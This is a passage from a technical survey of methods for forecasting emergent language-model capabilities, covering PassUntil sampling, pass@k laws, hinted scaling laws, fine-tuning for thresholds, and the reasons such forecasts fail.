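| 1.5 billion | 79.7% | 0.81% |

If there were 1,600 attempts, the trend on the hard problem rests on one, three and thirteen successes.

### Forecasting the 2.4-billion-parameter model

To extrapolate, Hu and colleagues use COD's law without the guessing floor or the ceiling, and with the number of parameters, N, in place of compute:

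pass rate ≈ exp(−cN^(−α))

where c and α are constants. They fitted it once to the benchmark average and once to each question separately, averaging the separate forecasts afterwards. Some questions had too few successes to fit, so for these they extrapolated the model's loss on a reference answer and converted it into a pass rate, using the relation between the two on easier questions.

They trained two series of models, one on code and one on a mix of code and text, and forecast the largest model in each from the six smaller ones:

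| Test | Measured pass rate | Fit to the average | Fit to each question |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, code series | 5.990% | 6.550% | 5.987% |
| HumanEval, mixed series | 4.279% | 5.191% | 4.402% |
| Date Understanding, mixed series | 0.346% | 0.377% | 0.352% |
| Emoji Movie, mixed series | 0.261% | 0.238% | 0.311% |

Fitting each question separately helped on three of the four tests. The first forecast was off by 0.05% of the measured value, the figure Hu and colleagues report in their abstract. Such a small error is partly luck, because even 1,600 attempts per problem would leave a sampling error of up to 0.05 percentage points in the measured rate, more than ten times the forecast's error. On Emoji Movie, where a model names a film from a row of emojis, the same method was off by 19%.

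The forecasts also do not reach far. The 2.4-billion-parameter model used only about 2.5 times the compute of the 1.5-billion-parameter one.

At such low pass rates, an occasional lucky answer can hide real progress. Hu and colleagues removed nine of 50 Emoji Movie questions because the film's title was a common word, such as "it", which a model might produce by accident. Large and small models did about equally well on those questions. Lucky answers are also why PassUntil does not work on multiple-choice tests.

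### Growth faster than the law

Under Hu and colleagues' law, log(−log pass rate) falls in a straight line against log N. They also tested eight BIG-Bench tasks in which a model must copy an odd pattern from a few examples, such as rewriting 2015-10-22 as !10!22!2015!. On five of them, the curve got steeper as models grew, which they call accelerated emergence. A forecaster who extended the straight line would have predicted the rise too late. On the other three, one or two of the smallest models never succeeded in 100,000 attempts, which left too few points to judge.

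Hu and colleagues prove that when a model must get every step of a task right, growth slows if each step follows their law. The easy steps improve quickly and then have little room left to improve, so the slowest step increasingly limits the total. This is the opposite of the sudden jumps that multi-step tasks are commonly thought to produce.

They propose instead that a model contains several circuits, or internal mechanisms, that can each solve the task, and that the best one determines the result. Suppose one circuit has a −log pass rate of 4N^(−0.1) and another 10N^(−0.5), with N measured relative to the smallest model. The second starts with a much lower pass rate but overtakes the first once N has grown about tenfold, and from then on the model's pass rate climbs faster.

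A curve with two circuits fitted the results better than the original law, but this is weak support because the curve has twice as many constants and there were at most seven models per task. Hu and colleagues describe their validation of the hypothesis as superficial. Mixed difficulty could produce the same acceleration, since an average can rise faster once results on the hard questions begin to improve. Hu and colleagues fitted only the average over 20 questions per task, assuming that the questions differed little in difficulty.

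### How the spread of success rates shapes the average

Many coding and mathematics benchmarks report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. (This k has nothing to do with the exponent in OpenAI's law.)

As Schaeffer and colleagues showed in their study of repeated sampling, the hardest questions determine how fast the average failure rate falls. Their theorem gives the exact relation. Suppose that near zero, the density of questions with pass rate p is proportional to p^(b−1). Then for large k,

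−log(average pass@k) ∝ k^(−b)

They also prove the converse, that under mild conditions a power law in the average implies this shape near zero. If b is 1, the questions' success rates are spread evenly near zero, and halving the failures takes twice as many attempts. If b is 0.3, the rates are concentrated near zero, and it takes ten times as many. When Pythia models attempted 128 MATH problems, failures on each problem fell exponentially with more attempts, while the average across problems followed a power law.

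The logarithm is now outside the average. With a single attempt, −log of the average pass rate mostly reflects the easy questions. The hardest questions dominate only when k is large and the easy ones are nearly always solved. OpenAI's mean of logarithms gives the hardest questions that much weight even with a single attempt. We should not expect a law fitted to one of these quantities to describe the other.

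The shape near zero is also the hardest to observe. With 1,000 attempts per question, a pass rate below 0.1% usually looks like zero. Schaeffer and colleagues count the questions below this limit and fit a distribution of pass rates that puts the same share of questions below it. On synthetic data, this method estimated b with about a tenth of the relative error of a straight-line fit.

Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, show two problems with straight-line fits. The estimates for different k come from the same samples, so their errors are not independent, and the power law may appear only at values of k beyond the data. For example, if the failure rate after k attempts is 0.8/k + 0.1/k^0.1, it is 90% after one attempt and 16% after ten. A power law through those two points predicts 0.09% after 10,000 attempts, but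 the actual rate is 4%.

Their team, which includes several members of the earlier one, also found that the earlier method overestimates the number of very hard questions. They replace it with a beta distribution of pass rates, fitted directly to the counts of successes and attempts, and they allocate more of the attempts to questions that the model rarely solves. Their formula for the best allocation, which assumes the pass rates are known, gives the most attempts to questions with a pass rate of 1/(2k), or 0.05% when forecasting pass@1,000. On the datasets they tested, the new estimates were at least as good as the earlier ones. But the forecast still relies on the beta curve for questions that no sample solved, and a few impossible questions would make it wrong.

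### From repeated attempts to training compute

The laws for repeated attempts describe one model at a time. To forecast a larger model, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, fitted pass@k as a function of training compute:

−log(average pass@k) = E₀ + C₀ / C^a

E₀ is the part that more compute does not remove, and all three constants depend on k. The data came from Pythia models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, saved at several points in training and tested on 128 problems from GSM8K and 128 from MATH.

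On GSM8K with one attempt, E₀ was about 2, which implies a maximum accuracy of 14%, but Xu and colleagues' 70-billion-parameter model scored 88.55%. Better training data could explain part of the difference, but fitting a single curve to an average can also produce a false ceiling, as it did in the invented benchmark used to explain COD. With 100 attempts, E₀ fell to about zero, and with 10,000, the exponent *a* had risen from 0.12 to 0.38. On MATH, E₀ was still 0.45 at 10,000 attempts. Allowing more attempts therefore captures hard questions that a single attempt misses.

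Schaeffer and colleagues then left out the largest model, which used 2.16 × 10²² FLOPs (M ≈ 1.3), and tried to predict its results from models that used less compute. On GSM8K, forecasts for one or 100 attempts were reliable if the fit included models within about a factor of 100 of the largest model's compute. The error then settled at around 10% of −log(pass@k). If the true pass rate were 5%, the forecast would fall between 3.7% and 6.7%. For 10,000 attempts, the fit needed models within a factor of about 30 of the largest model's compute.

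They tried two other predictors. One replaced compute with separate terms for parameters and training tokens. It fit the existing models more closely but did not clearly improve the forecast. It does explain one way a forecast from compute can fail. If the two terms shrink with exponents of 0.6 and a developer makes a model four times too large for its compute budget, the model performs like a well-proportioned one trained with about a third of the compute.

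The other predictor was the probability a model assigns to a reference solution. On GSM8K, the fitted constants stayed stable even when the fit used only models with 100,000 times less compute than the target. Schaeffer and colleagues consider this promising for long-range forecasts. However, the forecast error was no lower overall, and on MATH one of the constants was stable over only a factor of 100 in compute. The method also needs the target model's probability for the reference solutions, which a forecaster would have to predict before the model exists.

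The sampling took about 500 million answers for GSM8K alone. Schaeffer and colleagues estimate that it cost more than $112,000, but their calculation uses 320,000 attempts per problem, while the paper's text gives 32,000. With 32,000 attempts, the minimum cost is about $11,000.

Krajewski and colleagues put compute and attempts into one formula:

log(−log pass@k) = A + α log C + β log k + δ log C log k

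The last term reflects the team's finding on HumanEval that extra attempts help larger models more. They fitted the law to models below 6 × 10²¹ FLOPs and up to 32 attempts. On results outside that range, the mean error was 2.8 percentage points. For single attempts, their simpler law was off by 1.7 points on HumanEval and 1.5 points on LBPP, another coding benchmark, where the error was 13% of the true score. When the team trained similar models on C4, a collection of web text, performance on code and mathematics stayed at chance. A pass-rate law therefore applies only to models with comparable training data.

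These laws also describe models straight after their main training, and Krajewski and colleagues warn that later tuning can change the results. *Before They Can Solve* (2026) uses the untuned base model to predict how well coding agents, which carry out programming tasks over many steps, will perform after such tuning. Long tasks make the sampling problem worse, since ten thousand attempts at a job that takes hours take far more compute than writing ten thousand short functions. Giving the model part of the solution produces some successes to count with less compute.

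## Giving hints when small models score near zero

Sampling until a model succeeds takes more attempts as the pass rate falls, and PassUntil still left some questions without a single success. Another way to get scores above zero is to make the questions easier. Van Adrichem and colleagues at Stanford University give models a measured amount of help on each question and record accuracy at many levels of help. They then fit one formula, called a hinted scaling law, that relates accuracy to both model scale and the amount of help, and use it to forecast a larger model's accuracy with no help.

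Item response theory can forecast results on hard questions only if the test also includes easier questions that measure the same ability. Adding hints to the hard questions creates these easier ones.

### Three kinds of hint

The hint level H measures how much help the prompt gives, and H = 0 is the original benchmark. Two kinds of hint start from a correct worked solution with the final answer removed so that the model cannot copy it. In truncation, the prompt includes only the first fraction H of the solution. In masking, the prompt includes the full solution with a randomly chosen fraction 1 − H of its words replaced by a mask marker.

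The third kind, logit mixing, uses a stronger model as a teacher. It adds the teacher's logits, the raw scores for each possible next token, to the model's own:

mixed score = model's score + H × teacher's score

Suppose there are two candidate tokens, and the model scores the wrong one 2 higher while the teacher scores the right one 4 higher. Without a hint, the right token has a 12% probability. This rises to 50% at H = 0.5 and 88% at H = 1. H can go well above 1, but at very high values only the teacher's scores matter and every model gets the same accuracy.

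The main tests use Delphi, a series of models that the open-source Marin project trained with a single recipe at increasing compute budgets. Van Adrichem and colleagues used twelve budgets from 3 × 10¹⁸ to 10²³ FLOPs (M from −2.5 to 2). On the GSM8K school word problems, accuracy without hints stays near zero up to about 10²² FLOPs. When the hint is the solution with half its words masked, every model from 9 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs upwards scores above 7%, so differences between models show up with about a thousandth of the compute.

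Accuracy rose smoothly with the hint level. With masking it climbed steadily, but with truncation it changed little until the prompt showed most of the solution. Delphi models below 10²² FLOPs reached at most 12% accuracy, even when given the full solution without the answer.

Some hints add no information. As a control, the team tried giving the model the right answer with probability H and otherwise letting it answer normally:

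hinted accuracy = H + (1 − H) × unhinted accuracy

Two models that both score zero will then both score 50% at H = 0.5, even if one is much closer to solving the problems. The team proves that a hint cannot improve any forecast if its effect depends only on the unhinted score. A useful hint has to produce different scores for models that score the same without it.

### One formula for scale and hints

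The team's formula, the floored sigmoid law, is

accuracy = max(F, L + (A − L) × σ(β₁M + β₂H + β₃)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A and L are the upper and lower limits of an S-shaped curve. F is a floor that cuts off the bottom of the curve, so accuracy can stay level and then start to climb at a definite point. β₁ sets the effect of a tenfold increase in compute, β₂ sets the effect of one unit of hint, and β₃ shifts the curve sideways.

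The table shows an invented example with F = 2.5%, L = 0, A = 1, β₁ = 2.5, β₂ = 5 and β₃ = −6.

| Training compute (FLOPs) | No hint | H = 1 | H = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁹ | 2.5% | 2.5% | 27% |
| 10²⁰ | 2.5% | 2.9% | 82% |
| 10²¹ | 2.5% | 27% | 98% |
| 10²² | 2.9% | 82% | 100% |
| 10²³ | 27% | 98% | 100% |

A forecaster who has only the first two rows, and knows L and A, can work out the last row. The calculation is easiest in log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), which are −3.5 for an accuracy of 2.9%, −1 for 27% and 1.5 for 82%. At H = 2, ten times the compute raises the log-odds from −1 to 1.5, so β₁ is 2.5. For the 10²⁰ model, going from H = 1 to H = 2 raises the log-odds from −3.5 to 1.5, so β₂ is 5. One unit of hint therefore has the same effect as two units of M, or a hundredfold increase in compute. The table shows this too, as the 10²¹ model with H = 1 does as well as the 10²³ model without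 a hint.

The forecast for the 10²³ model starts from the 10²⁰ model's log-odds of −3.5 at H = 1. The thousandfold increase in compute adds 3 × 2.5, and removing the hint subtracts 5. This gives log-odds of −1, or a probability of 27%.

The threshold is the point where the curve rises above the floor, F. Without hints, the log-odds are 2.5M − 6, and a floor of 2.5% corresponds to log-odds of −3.66, so the threshold is at M = 0.93, or 8.6 × 10²¹ FLOPs. This gives the forecaster a fixed rule for finding the threshold, which Slice-and-Sandwich lacks, but the threshold is sensitive to F. A floor of 1% would put it at 2.4 times less compute, although the forecast for the 10²³ model would be the same.

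The last step down to H = 0 is the weak point of the forecast. The small models are at the floor there, so we cannot measure from their scores how much removing the rest of the hint lowers the log-odds. If the drop were 4 instead of 5, the forecast would be 50%, and if it were 6, the forecast would be 12%. The law also requires the exchange rate between hints and compute to be the same everywhere above the floor. In the Delphi data, this holds well for logit mixing. With masking, the rate changes among the smaller models near the floor, where the forecast depends on it most.

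### Forecasting the largest Delphi model

For logit mixing on Delphi, the teacher was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with the worked solution in its prompt. The two models' scores can be added because both models split text into the same tokens. The model card for one Delphi model, Marin's *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*, confirms that the series uses the Llama 3 tokenizer.

The largest Delphi model, trained with 10²³ FLOPs, scored 25.9% on GSM8K. A hinted law fitted to models trained with at most 10²⁰ FLOPs forecast this score to within 3 percentage points. An ordinary sigmoid fitted to the same models' unhinted scores gave a forecast 13 points too low, and including models up to 10²² FLOPs only reduced the error to 12 points. A sigmoid fitted to only the three smallest models gave a forecast that was too high, because their scores barely constrain the curve.

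The team repeated the forecast with nine different sets of small models. The hinted law's error averaged 3.3 points and was largest, at 6.6 points, when the biggest model in the fit had used 0.03% of the target's compute.

Errors in percentage points look large here because the target is on a steep part of the curve. With the slope in the worked example, a 13-point miss at this level corresponds to an error of roughly a factor of two in compute. The standard law therefore predicted the score poorly but did better at predicting when a model would reach it.

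Masking and truncation did less well separately. When the target model had more than ten times the compute of the largest model in the fit, forecasts were too low with masking and too high with truncation. The average of the two was much better, but only because their errors happened to offset each other, and a forecaster cannot count on that for a new benchmark.

Marin had already forecast Delphi's results with a different method. Its preregistered forecast used 300 times less compute than the final run and predicted the largest model's training loss to within 0.2%. For benchmarks, Marin first predicted a smooth score from compute, then converted it into accuracy with a curve fitted to outside models. Van Adrichem and colleagues tested this method on GSM8K. When they fitted both steps to small Delphi models alone, the forecast stayed near zero and missed by 16 to 24 points. Adding eleven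 outside models fixed the conversion, but small errors in the predicted score still caused large errors in the predicted accuracy. A developer training the most capable model so far would have neither such outside models nor COD's anchor.

### Why several seeds matter

For each compute budget below 10²³ FLOPs, the Stanford team had three models that differed only in their random seed, and fitted the law to their average. With only one seed per budget, the mean error rose from 3.3 to 10.2 points.

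Averaging three independent runs should reduce random variation by a factor of about 1.7, so a threefold improvement is more than this reduction alone would suggest. Fitting a curve with a floor may magnify the noise, or the original seeds may have been unlucky. Either way, much of the method's advantage came from training the small models more than once, which takes little compute at their size.

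*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also shows how much the seed can matter near a threshold. It compared ten seeds at each of five Pythia sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters. On a simple repetition task, all ten models at each of the two largest sizes learned to continue the pattern, but some of the smaller models never did. Those that learned it did so at widely different points in training. In each case, the jump in ability came when the model learned which earlier tokens to attend to. Copying the new attention patterns into the model saved just before the jump recovered most of the ability.

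*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* describes a similar split on MMLU. The researchers reset the last attention layer and the output layer of a Qwen2.5 model with half a billion parameters to random values, then trained it further on news text and some MMLU questions. They used 80 seeds with a tenth of the data from MMLU, and the results formed two clusters, one near 0% and the other at 25% or above. The models in the first cluster had not learned to answer in the multiple-choice format.

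An average can be a poor forecast of a single run when results split like this, and a developer usually trains the largest model only once. If half of all runs would score 0% and half 50%, the average would be 25%, but no run would score close to it. The 25.9% that the hinted law was meant to predict also comes from a single run, so a 3-point error could be smaller than the difference between two training runs of the target model.

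### Released models and harder tests

Van Adrichem and colleagues also tested the released model families Qwen2.5, Qwen3, Qwen3.5 and Gemma-3 on 60 AIME competition problems and 176 questions from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a collection of very difficult expert questions. They measured scale by the number of parameters and averaged the forecasts from masking and truncation. Across these families and Delphi, the averaged forecasts had a median error of 4.3 points, compared with 21 for the standard law, and were closer in 17 of 19 tests.

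In the most extreme case, the fit used only the two smallest Qwen2.5 models. The standard law predicted that the 32-billion-parameter model would score close to 100% on AIME. The model scored 12%, and the forecast made with hints was off by 3.0 points.

The standard law is a weak baseline in such cases. Always predicting zero would have given errors of 12 points on Qwen2.5, 11 on Qwen3 (on HLE) and 23 on Gemma-3 (on AIME). For two of these three families, that is smaller than the standard law's median error. The hinted forecasts still look better than always predicting zero, but by much less than the drop in error from 21 to 4.3 suggests.

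The main comparison also leaves out families in which every model scores zero, because the team considered that forecast trivial. Including them would have tested for false alarms. An appendix plots forecasts for two families that come close, Qwen2.5 and Gemma-3, whose models score between 2% and 4% on HLE at every size. The floored sigmoid can at least express a forecast of continued low scores, by placing the threshold beyond the target, while Slice-and-Sandwich's polynomials cannot.

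### Fine-tuning as a kind of hint

In Snell and colleagues' fine-tuning method, H corresponds to the number of training examples, and a prompt with a few examples is the case H = 0. They fitted their law only to versions of the 3-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA, nearly all of which scored close to chance. From these they forecast a threshold that the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models crossed later in training.

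On all four benchmarks, the forecast threshold was within 0.1 nats of the true one (a nat is the unit of training loss when logarithms are natural). The lead was 4.3-fold on MMLU, 3.9-fold on GSM8K, and 2.3-fold on CoLA, which tests whether a model can tell if a sentence is grammatical. The GSM8K figure is approximate because one forecast failed even though another that used less compute succeeded.

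Snell and colleagues also made a forecast they could not check. On APPS, a hard coding benchmark, even the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA 2 solved only 0.16% of problems on the first attempt. After fine-tuning all three LLaMA 2 sizes, they placed the threshold 0.15 nats beyond the largest one, which they converted to about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. By the same conversion, 0.1 nats near that scale corresponds to a factor of two to three in parameters, so a forecast could be wrong by that factor and still meet their standard for success.

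The law fitted with hints seems to forecast further ahead. On GSM8K, Delphi's accuracy starts to rise from near zero at about 100 times the compute of the largest model in the 10²⁰ fit, while fine-tuning gave a lead of 3.9 times. But these leads are hard to compare, because Snell and colleagues measured the error in the threshold, while the Stanford team measured the error in accuracy at one larger model. The Delphi fit also benefited from a teacher that could already solve the problems.

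Neither group can fully explain why its method works. Snell and colleagues do not know whether fine-tuning speeds up a change that would have come with scale or only brings out an ability the model already has. Berti and colleagues also point out this gap. With hints, a model may be good at following a solution without being good at finding one. Van Adrichem and colleagues saw signs of this when they used hints to rank seven weak models on AIME. The ranking agreed best with the true one when the prompt included 70% of the solution, and much less when it included all of it.

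### Smaller boards

The idea of fitting difficulty and scale together predates its use on language models. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, trained about 200 AlphaZero agents, which learn by playing against themselves, on Hex boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9. On each board, the best agents' strength stayed level at first, then rose with log compute, and levelled off at perfect play. Jones fitted all the boards with one formula, in which a sloping line joins two flat ones and board size determines the position of the lines.

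Curves fitted to results on the smaller boards predicted results on the larger ones well, and the error shrank quickly as Jones added boards to the fit. Each step up in board size required seven times as much compute for perfect play. The paper gives a factor of four for the point where agents first beat random play, but its printed coefficients imply a factor of about two. With either factor, the ratio between the compute needed for perfect play and the compute needed to beat random play grows with board size. A law with a single exchange rate, like the one for hints, would not capture this growth.

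Hex is also a cleaner case than a language benchmark, because a smaller board is still the same game and perfect play sets a fixed upper limit on performance. A word problem with half its solution filled in is less clearly the same task as the original.

### Finding solutions, teachers and models

Truncation and masking require a correct worked solution to every problem. GSM8K includes these solutions. For AIME and HLE, the Stanford team had stronger AI models write them, and kept only the HLE questions for which they could get a correct solution. So on those two benchmarks, they were forecasting when weaker models would catch up with stronger ones. For an ability that no model has yet, people would have to write the solutions.

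Logit mixing needs a teacher that uses the same tokens as the models it helps. Most released families have their own tokenizer, so the team used larger models from the same family as teachers. These often wrote unnatural solutions that mentioned the hint. The method can also help weak models too much. On Qwen2.5, smaller models did better than larger ones at intermediate hint levels because their scores were flatter and the teacher could override them more easily. Rescaling the teacher's scores to match each model's largely fixed this and cut the forecast error from 6.4 points to 4.8, but the team chose that correction after seeing the problem.

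Of the five families, only Delphi consists of models trained on one recipe at controlled budgets. The result within 3 points is therefore based on one series, one benchmark and one target model. The errors on the other families may partly reflect differences in how their developers trained each size.

*Before They Can Solve* applies hinting to coding agents. The researchers replay a successful agent's work up to the step that fixes the program, then let an untuned base model try that step 16 times. They ranked ten base models from the results, and the ranking almost perfectly matched that of the models' tuned versions on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems (rank correlation 0.988). A developer could use this ranking to choose which existing model to tune. Forecasting a larger model's performance would also require varying how much of the work the model is given and fitting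 the results across a series of models trained in the same way.

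## What makes these forecasts fail

Every method so far extends a pattern from smaller models to a larger one. This works only if results follow a regular trend, the horizontal axis means the same thing for every model, developers keep training and using models in much the same way, and repeating a training run gives a similar result. Researchers have found exceptions to all four conditions.

### How often the trend is regular

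Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study. They looked for tasks on which performance closely follows a formula such as

performance = a × e^(cx) + b

where x is the model's loss on a validation text (one set aside for testing) and a, b and c are constants. Only 18 tasks, or 39%, showed this kind of smooth improvement. On the other 28, performance got worse with scale, changed direction, jumped, was very noisy or showed no trend.

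That share depends on the range of models as well as on the tasks. If every model in a study scores at chance, the task will look trendless whatever happens at larger scale. When Lourie and colleagues compared results on ten of the tasks with those from the DataDecide models, three tasks showed different patterns. BoolQ looked trendless in DataDecide because those models cover a narrow range of loss, but it had a visible trend in the earlier study. CommonsenseQA had a clean curve in DataDecide but changed direction in the earlier study, which used fewer answer options. On MMLU, performance improved in both, but the shape of the curve and the amount of noise differed. A forecaster who borrows a curve's shape from a published study may therefore be copying a feature of that study's setup.

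Krajewski and colleagues dispute the claim that downstream performance can't be predicted reliably. They trained their own models, with up to 17 billion parameters, and kept the data mix and the ratio of tokens to parameters constant. Their simple law, which predicts accuracy directly, had a mean error of two points, slightly better than a more flexible formula that allows a bend in the curve. Forecasts that first predicted a model's loss on the right answers and then converted it into accuracy had about three times the error of the direct law, because mistakes in the first step grew in the second. Slice-and-Sandwich also works in two steps, so its errors could grow in the same way.

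The two results are compatible, because Krajewski and colleagues left runs that scored close to chance out of the fit. They report that extrapolation becomes reliable only beyond an amount of compute that differs between tasks. Their work is good evidence that accuracy follows a simple curve once it has begun to rise, but it does not help find where the rise begins. They also note that benchmarks that mix different kinds of task can still produce steps or reversals, and they suggest sorting questions by difficulty to learn when to expect a smooth trend.

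Some irregularity comes from poorly tuned small models. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, fitted scaling laws for training loss to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested them on a model with 268 million. They varied how many combinations of settings, such as the learning rate, they tried at each size. The law was not visible with four combinations, clear but imprecise with 64, and accurate only with 256. Small models are harder to tune, since only 7.9% of random settings brought a 4-million-parameter model within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million parameters.

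A badly tuned small model performs worse than its compute allows, which distorts the lower end of the curve. Anyone training a new series can avoid this with little extra compute, because the smallest models in the study took less than an hour to train on one graphics processor. Anyone using released models, as Wu and Lo did, has to accept the settings the developers chose.

In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) replaced the fixed formula with a neural network trained to continue accuracy curves. The network takes as input a model's accuracy during the first 20% of its training and the probabilities the model gives to individual words in a test text. On 66 tasks, its mean error was 1.99 points, compared with 3.56 for S-shaped curves, even though those curves used the true future loss. The fixed formulas' errors were about four times as large for unfamiliar model families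 as for new seeds of familiar models. The network's advantage comes partly from using data from the run it is predicting, so it cannot help a developer decide whether to start that run.

### Compute, loss or measured ability

Pooling model families distorts a curve, because some families gain more from the same compute than others. Take the S-shaped curve for a four-option test with k = 5, and suppose family A reaches the midpoint at M = 1.5 and family B at M = 2.5. A forecaster who pools five models sees this:

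| Log compute M | Family | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | A | 30.7% |
| 1.50 | A | 62.5% |
| 1.75 | B | 26.7% |
| 2.00 | B | 30.7% |
| 2.50 | B | 62.5% |

Accuracy across the two families combined rises, falls and rises again, although it never falls within either family. More models would smooth out the dip but leave the curve too shallow. With equal numbers from both families at every level of compute, average accuracy rises 37 points between M = 1.5 and M = 2.5. Accuracy within either family rises 64 points over the tenfold increase in compute centred on that family's midpoint.

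Mixing model families could therefore contribute to the hump on Wu and Lo's easy slices. It poorly explains the opposite movement on the hard slices, because a less efficient family should do worse on both.

Forecasts can use pretraining loss instead of compute. Loss reflects both a model's size and how long it has trained. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on up to three trillion tokens and tested checkpoints saved during training. On MMLU, C-Eval, GSM8K and a Chinese translation of GSM8K, all three sizes stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then improved. Models with the same loss did about equally well whatever their size.

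The team also trained 28 smaller models, none of which clearly did better than guessing on these four tests. The largest had 6 billion parameters and the longest run used 500 billion tokens, so none can have used more than 1.8 × 10²² FLOPs (M ≈ 1.3). That is below Wu and Lo's threshold for MMLU, M = 1.5, so these results agree well with it.

The figure of 2.2 does not apply to another developer's models, since loss depends on the training text and on how the model splits text into tokens. The team suggests measuring every model's loss on one public text, with a correction for vocabulary. But Lourie, Hu and Cho found that the choice of text can change which models seem to improve sooner. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in a conversation, models trained on the RedPajama collection seemed to improve sooner than models trained on C4 when scores were plotted against loss on C4, but later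 when they were plotted against loss on program code.

A common axis also doesn't let forecasters find the threshold in advance, because performance is flat at losses above 2.2. Snell and colleagues needed fine-tuning to overcome this.

Ruan and colleagues use their three measures of general ability to give each model an equivalent compute, the amount that a model from a reference family would need to perform equally well. If ability P in the reference family follows the line P = w log C + b, a model from any family with ability P has

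log(equivalent compute) = (P − b) / w

With family A as the reference, family B's model at M = 2.5 has an equivalent M of 1.5, and all five points in the table fall on one curve. Across 77 base models from 21 families, the three measures accounted for about 97% of the variation in benchmark scores, and the first alone accounted for nearly 80%.

This removes much of the distortion from mixing model families, but a forecast from a training budget still has to predict ability from compute. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) extracted similar measures from its own data and found that only the first rose clearly with compute. An ability that depends mainly on the other measures would be harder to forecast from a training budget.

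### When training and use change

Zhang and colleagues also studied whether the link between compute and performance holds over time. They used about 7,000 models released between 2022 and 2026. Most had gone through post-training, which covers everything developers do after the main training run, such as teaching a model to follow instructions or rewarding it for correct solutions. For each of six benchmarks, they fitted an S-shaped curve that 98% of models at a given pretraining compute should score at or below. They used one period's models to fit the curve and the next period's to check it.

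On four benchmarks, the share of newer models below the line was within two percentage points of 98%. The main exception was the hardest level of the MATH benchmark, where too many newer models scored above the line. The next was IFEval, a test of following instructions.

This test is easier than forecasting a larger model, because each check covered only the next three months and stayed within the range of compute already seen. The measure also makes errors look small, since a shortfall of two points means that twice as many models exceed the line as should. Even a flat line that ignored compute had an average calibration error of only 3.6 points on the newer models, compared with 2.2 for the S-shaped line. There is stronger evidence from another 2,400 models that the team tested, with releases up to March 2026. Lines fitted to the older models still held for most tasks, and MATH was again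 the main exception.

A separate fit by parameter count and release date shows how far performance moved between the start and end of the data. These are the estimated scores that the best models with 13 billion parameters could reach:

| Benchmark | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, hardest level | 3% | 94% |
| MMLU-Pro | 15% | 52% |

A forecast that 13-billion-parameter models would stay near 3% on MATH would have been badly wrong. However, the table does not isolate the effect of post-training, since newer models of the same size may also have trained on more or better text. When the team plotted MATH scores against compute instead of parameters, most of the progress was among models with a lot of compute, and models with less showed little sign of general improvement.

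Comparisons of base and post-trained models suggest that post-training matters more for some abilities than for others. On MMLU-Pro, base models scored close to the best post-trained models with similar compute, but on MATH and IFEval they scored far lower. A threshold estimated from base models is therefore more likely to remain useful for factual knowledge than for mathematics. A cleaner measurement would apply successive generations of post-training to the same base models and record how far each generation moved the threshold.

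Developers can also get more from a finished model by letting it reason for longer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes how extra computation while answering raised one model's scores on competition mathematics and PhD-level science questions. It also gives an older example, in which a prompt to work step by step made models much better at adding large numbers without any extra pretraining. Fine-tuning on a stronger model's answers can also take little data, and some researchers have produced highly capable models with as few as 1,000 examples.

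Suppose a forecaster tests models that answer immediately and places T at M = 3. If step-by-step reasoning helps as much as a tenfold increase in compute, T moves to M = 2, and an existing model may already have the ability. For a safety team, this error is worse than an ordinary one of the same size because it may leave no time to prepare.

Forecasters can more easily allow for known techniques. Ruan and colleagues fitted one curve to GSM8K scores with step-by-step reasoning and another to scores without it, using models with no more compute than Llama 2 7B. Both curves predicted stronger models' scores fairly well, including the growing benefit of reasoning. A forecaster can do the same for any technique that already works on small models, and publish a separate threshold for each. This isn't possible for a technique that nobody has invented yet. In Zhang and colleagues' framework, a breakthrough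 in training would be detectable only afterwards, when more new models than expected landed above the line.

### The luck of a single run

Most scaling curves contain only one training run per size, which can make them misleading. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* trained 200 small models of each size to add, then tested them on numbers longer than any in training. At many sizes the results split into successes and failures, so a curve with one model per size could show a sudden jump or steady improvement, depending on the random seeds.

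In this invented example, a run that learns the skill scores 90% and any other run scores zero:

| Model size | Chance of learning | Average accuracy | Most common result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 9% | 0% |
| 2 | 30% | 27% | 0% |
| 3 | 70% | 63% | 90% |
| 4 | 90% | 81% | 90% |

As models grow, the average result across training runs improves steadily, while the most common result jumps. Someone who trains one model at each size has a 23% chance of seeing a larger model fail after a smaller one has succeeded, which would look like inverse scaling. On a counting task in the same study, average accuracy fell over part of the size range as models grew. The average among successful runs did not fall, so the drop came from models succeeding less often.

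On the addition task, the first successes appeared suddenly when models reached three layers, though most runs at that size still failed. Training many small models could therefore give an earlier warning than training one model at each size, just as sampling many answers can reveal a rare correct one. But few developers could afford hundreds of training runs at close to the size of a modern language model.

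The variation may also shrink well above the threshold. The MMLU results that formed two clusters came from a Qwen2.5 model with half a billion parameters. In the same experiment on the 1.5-billion-parameter model, all 80 versions scored around chance or better.

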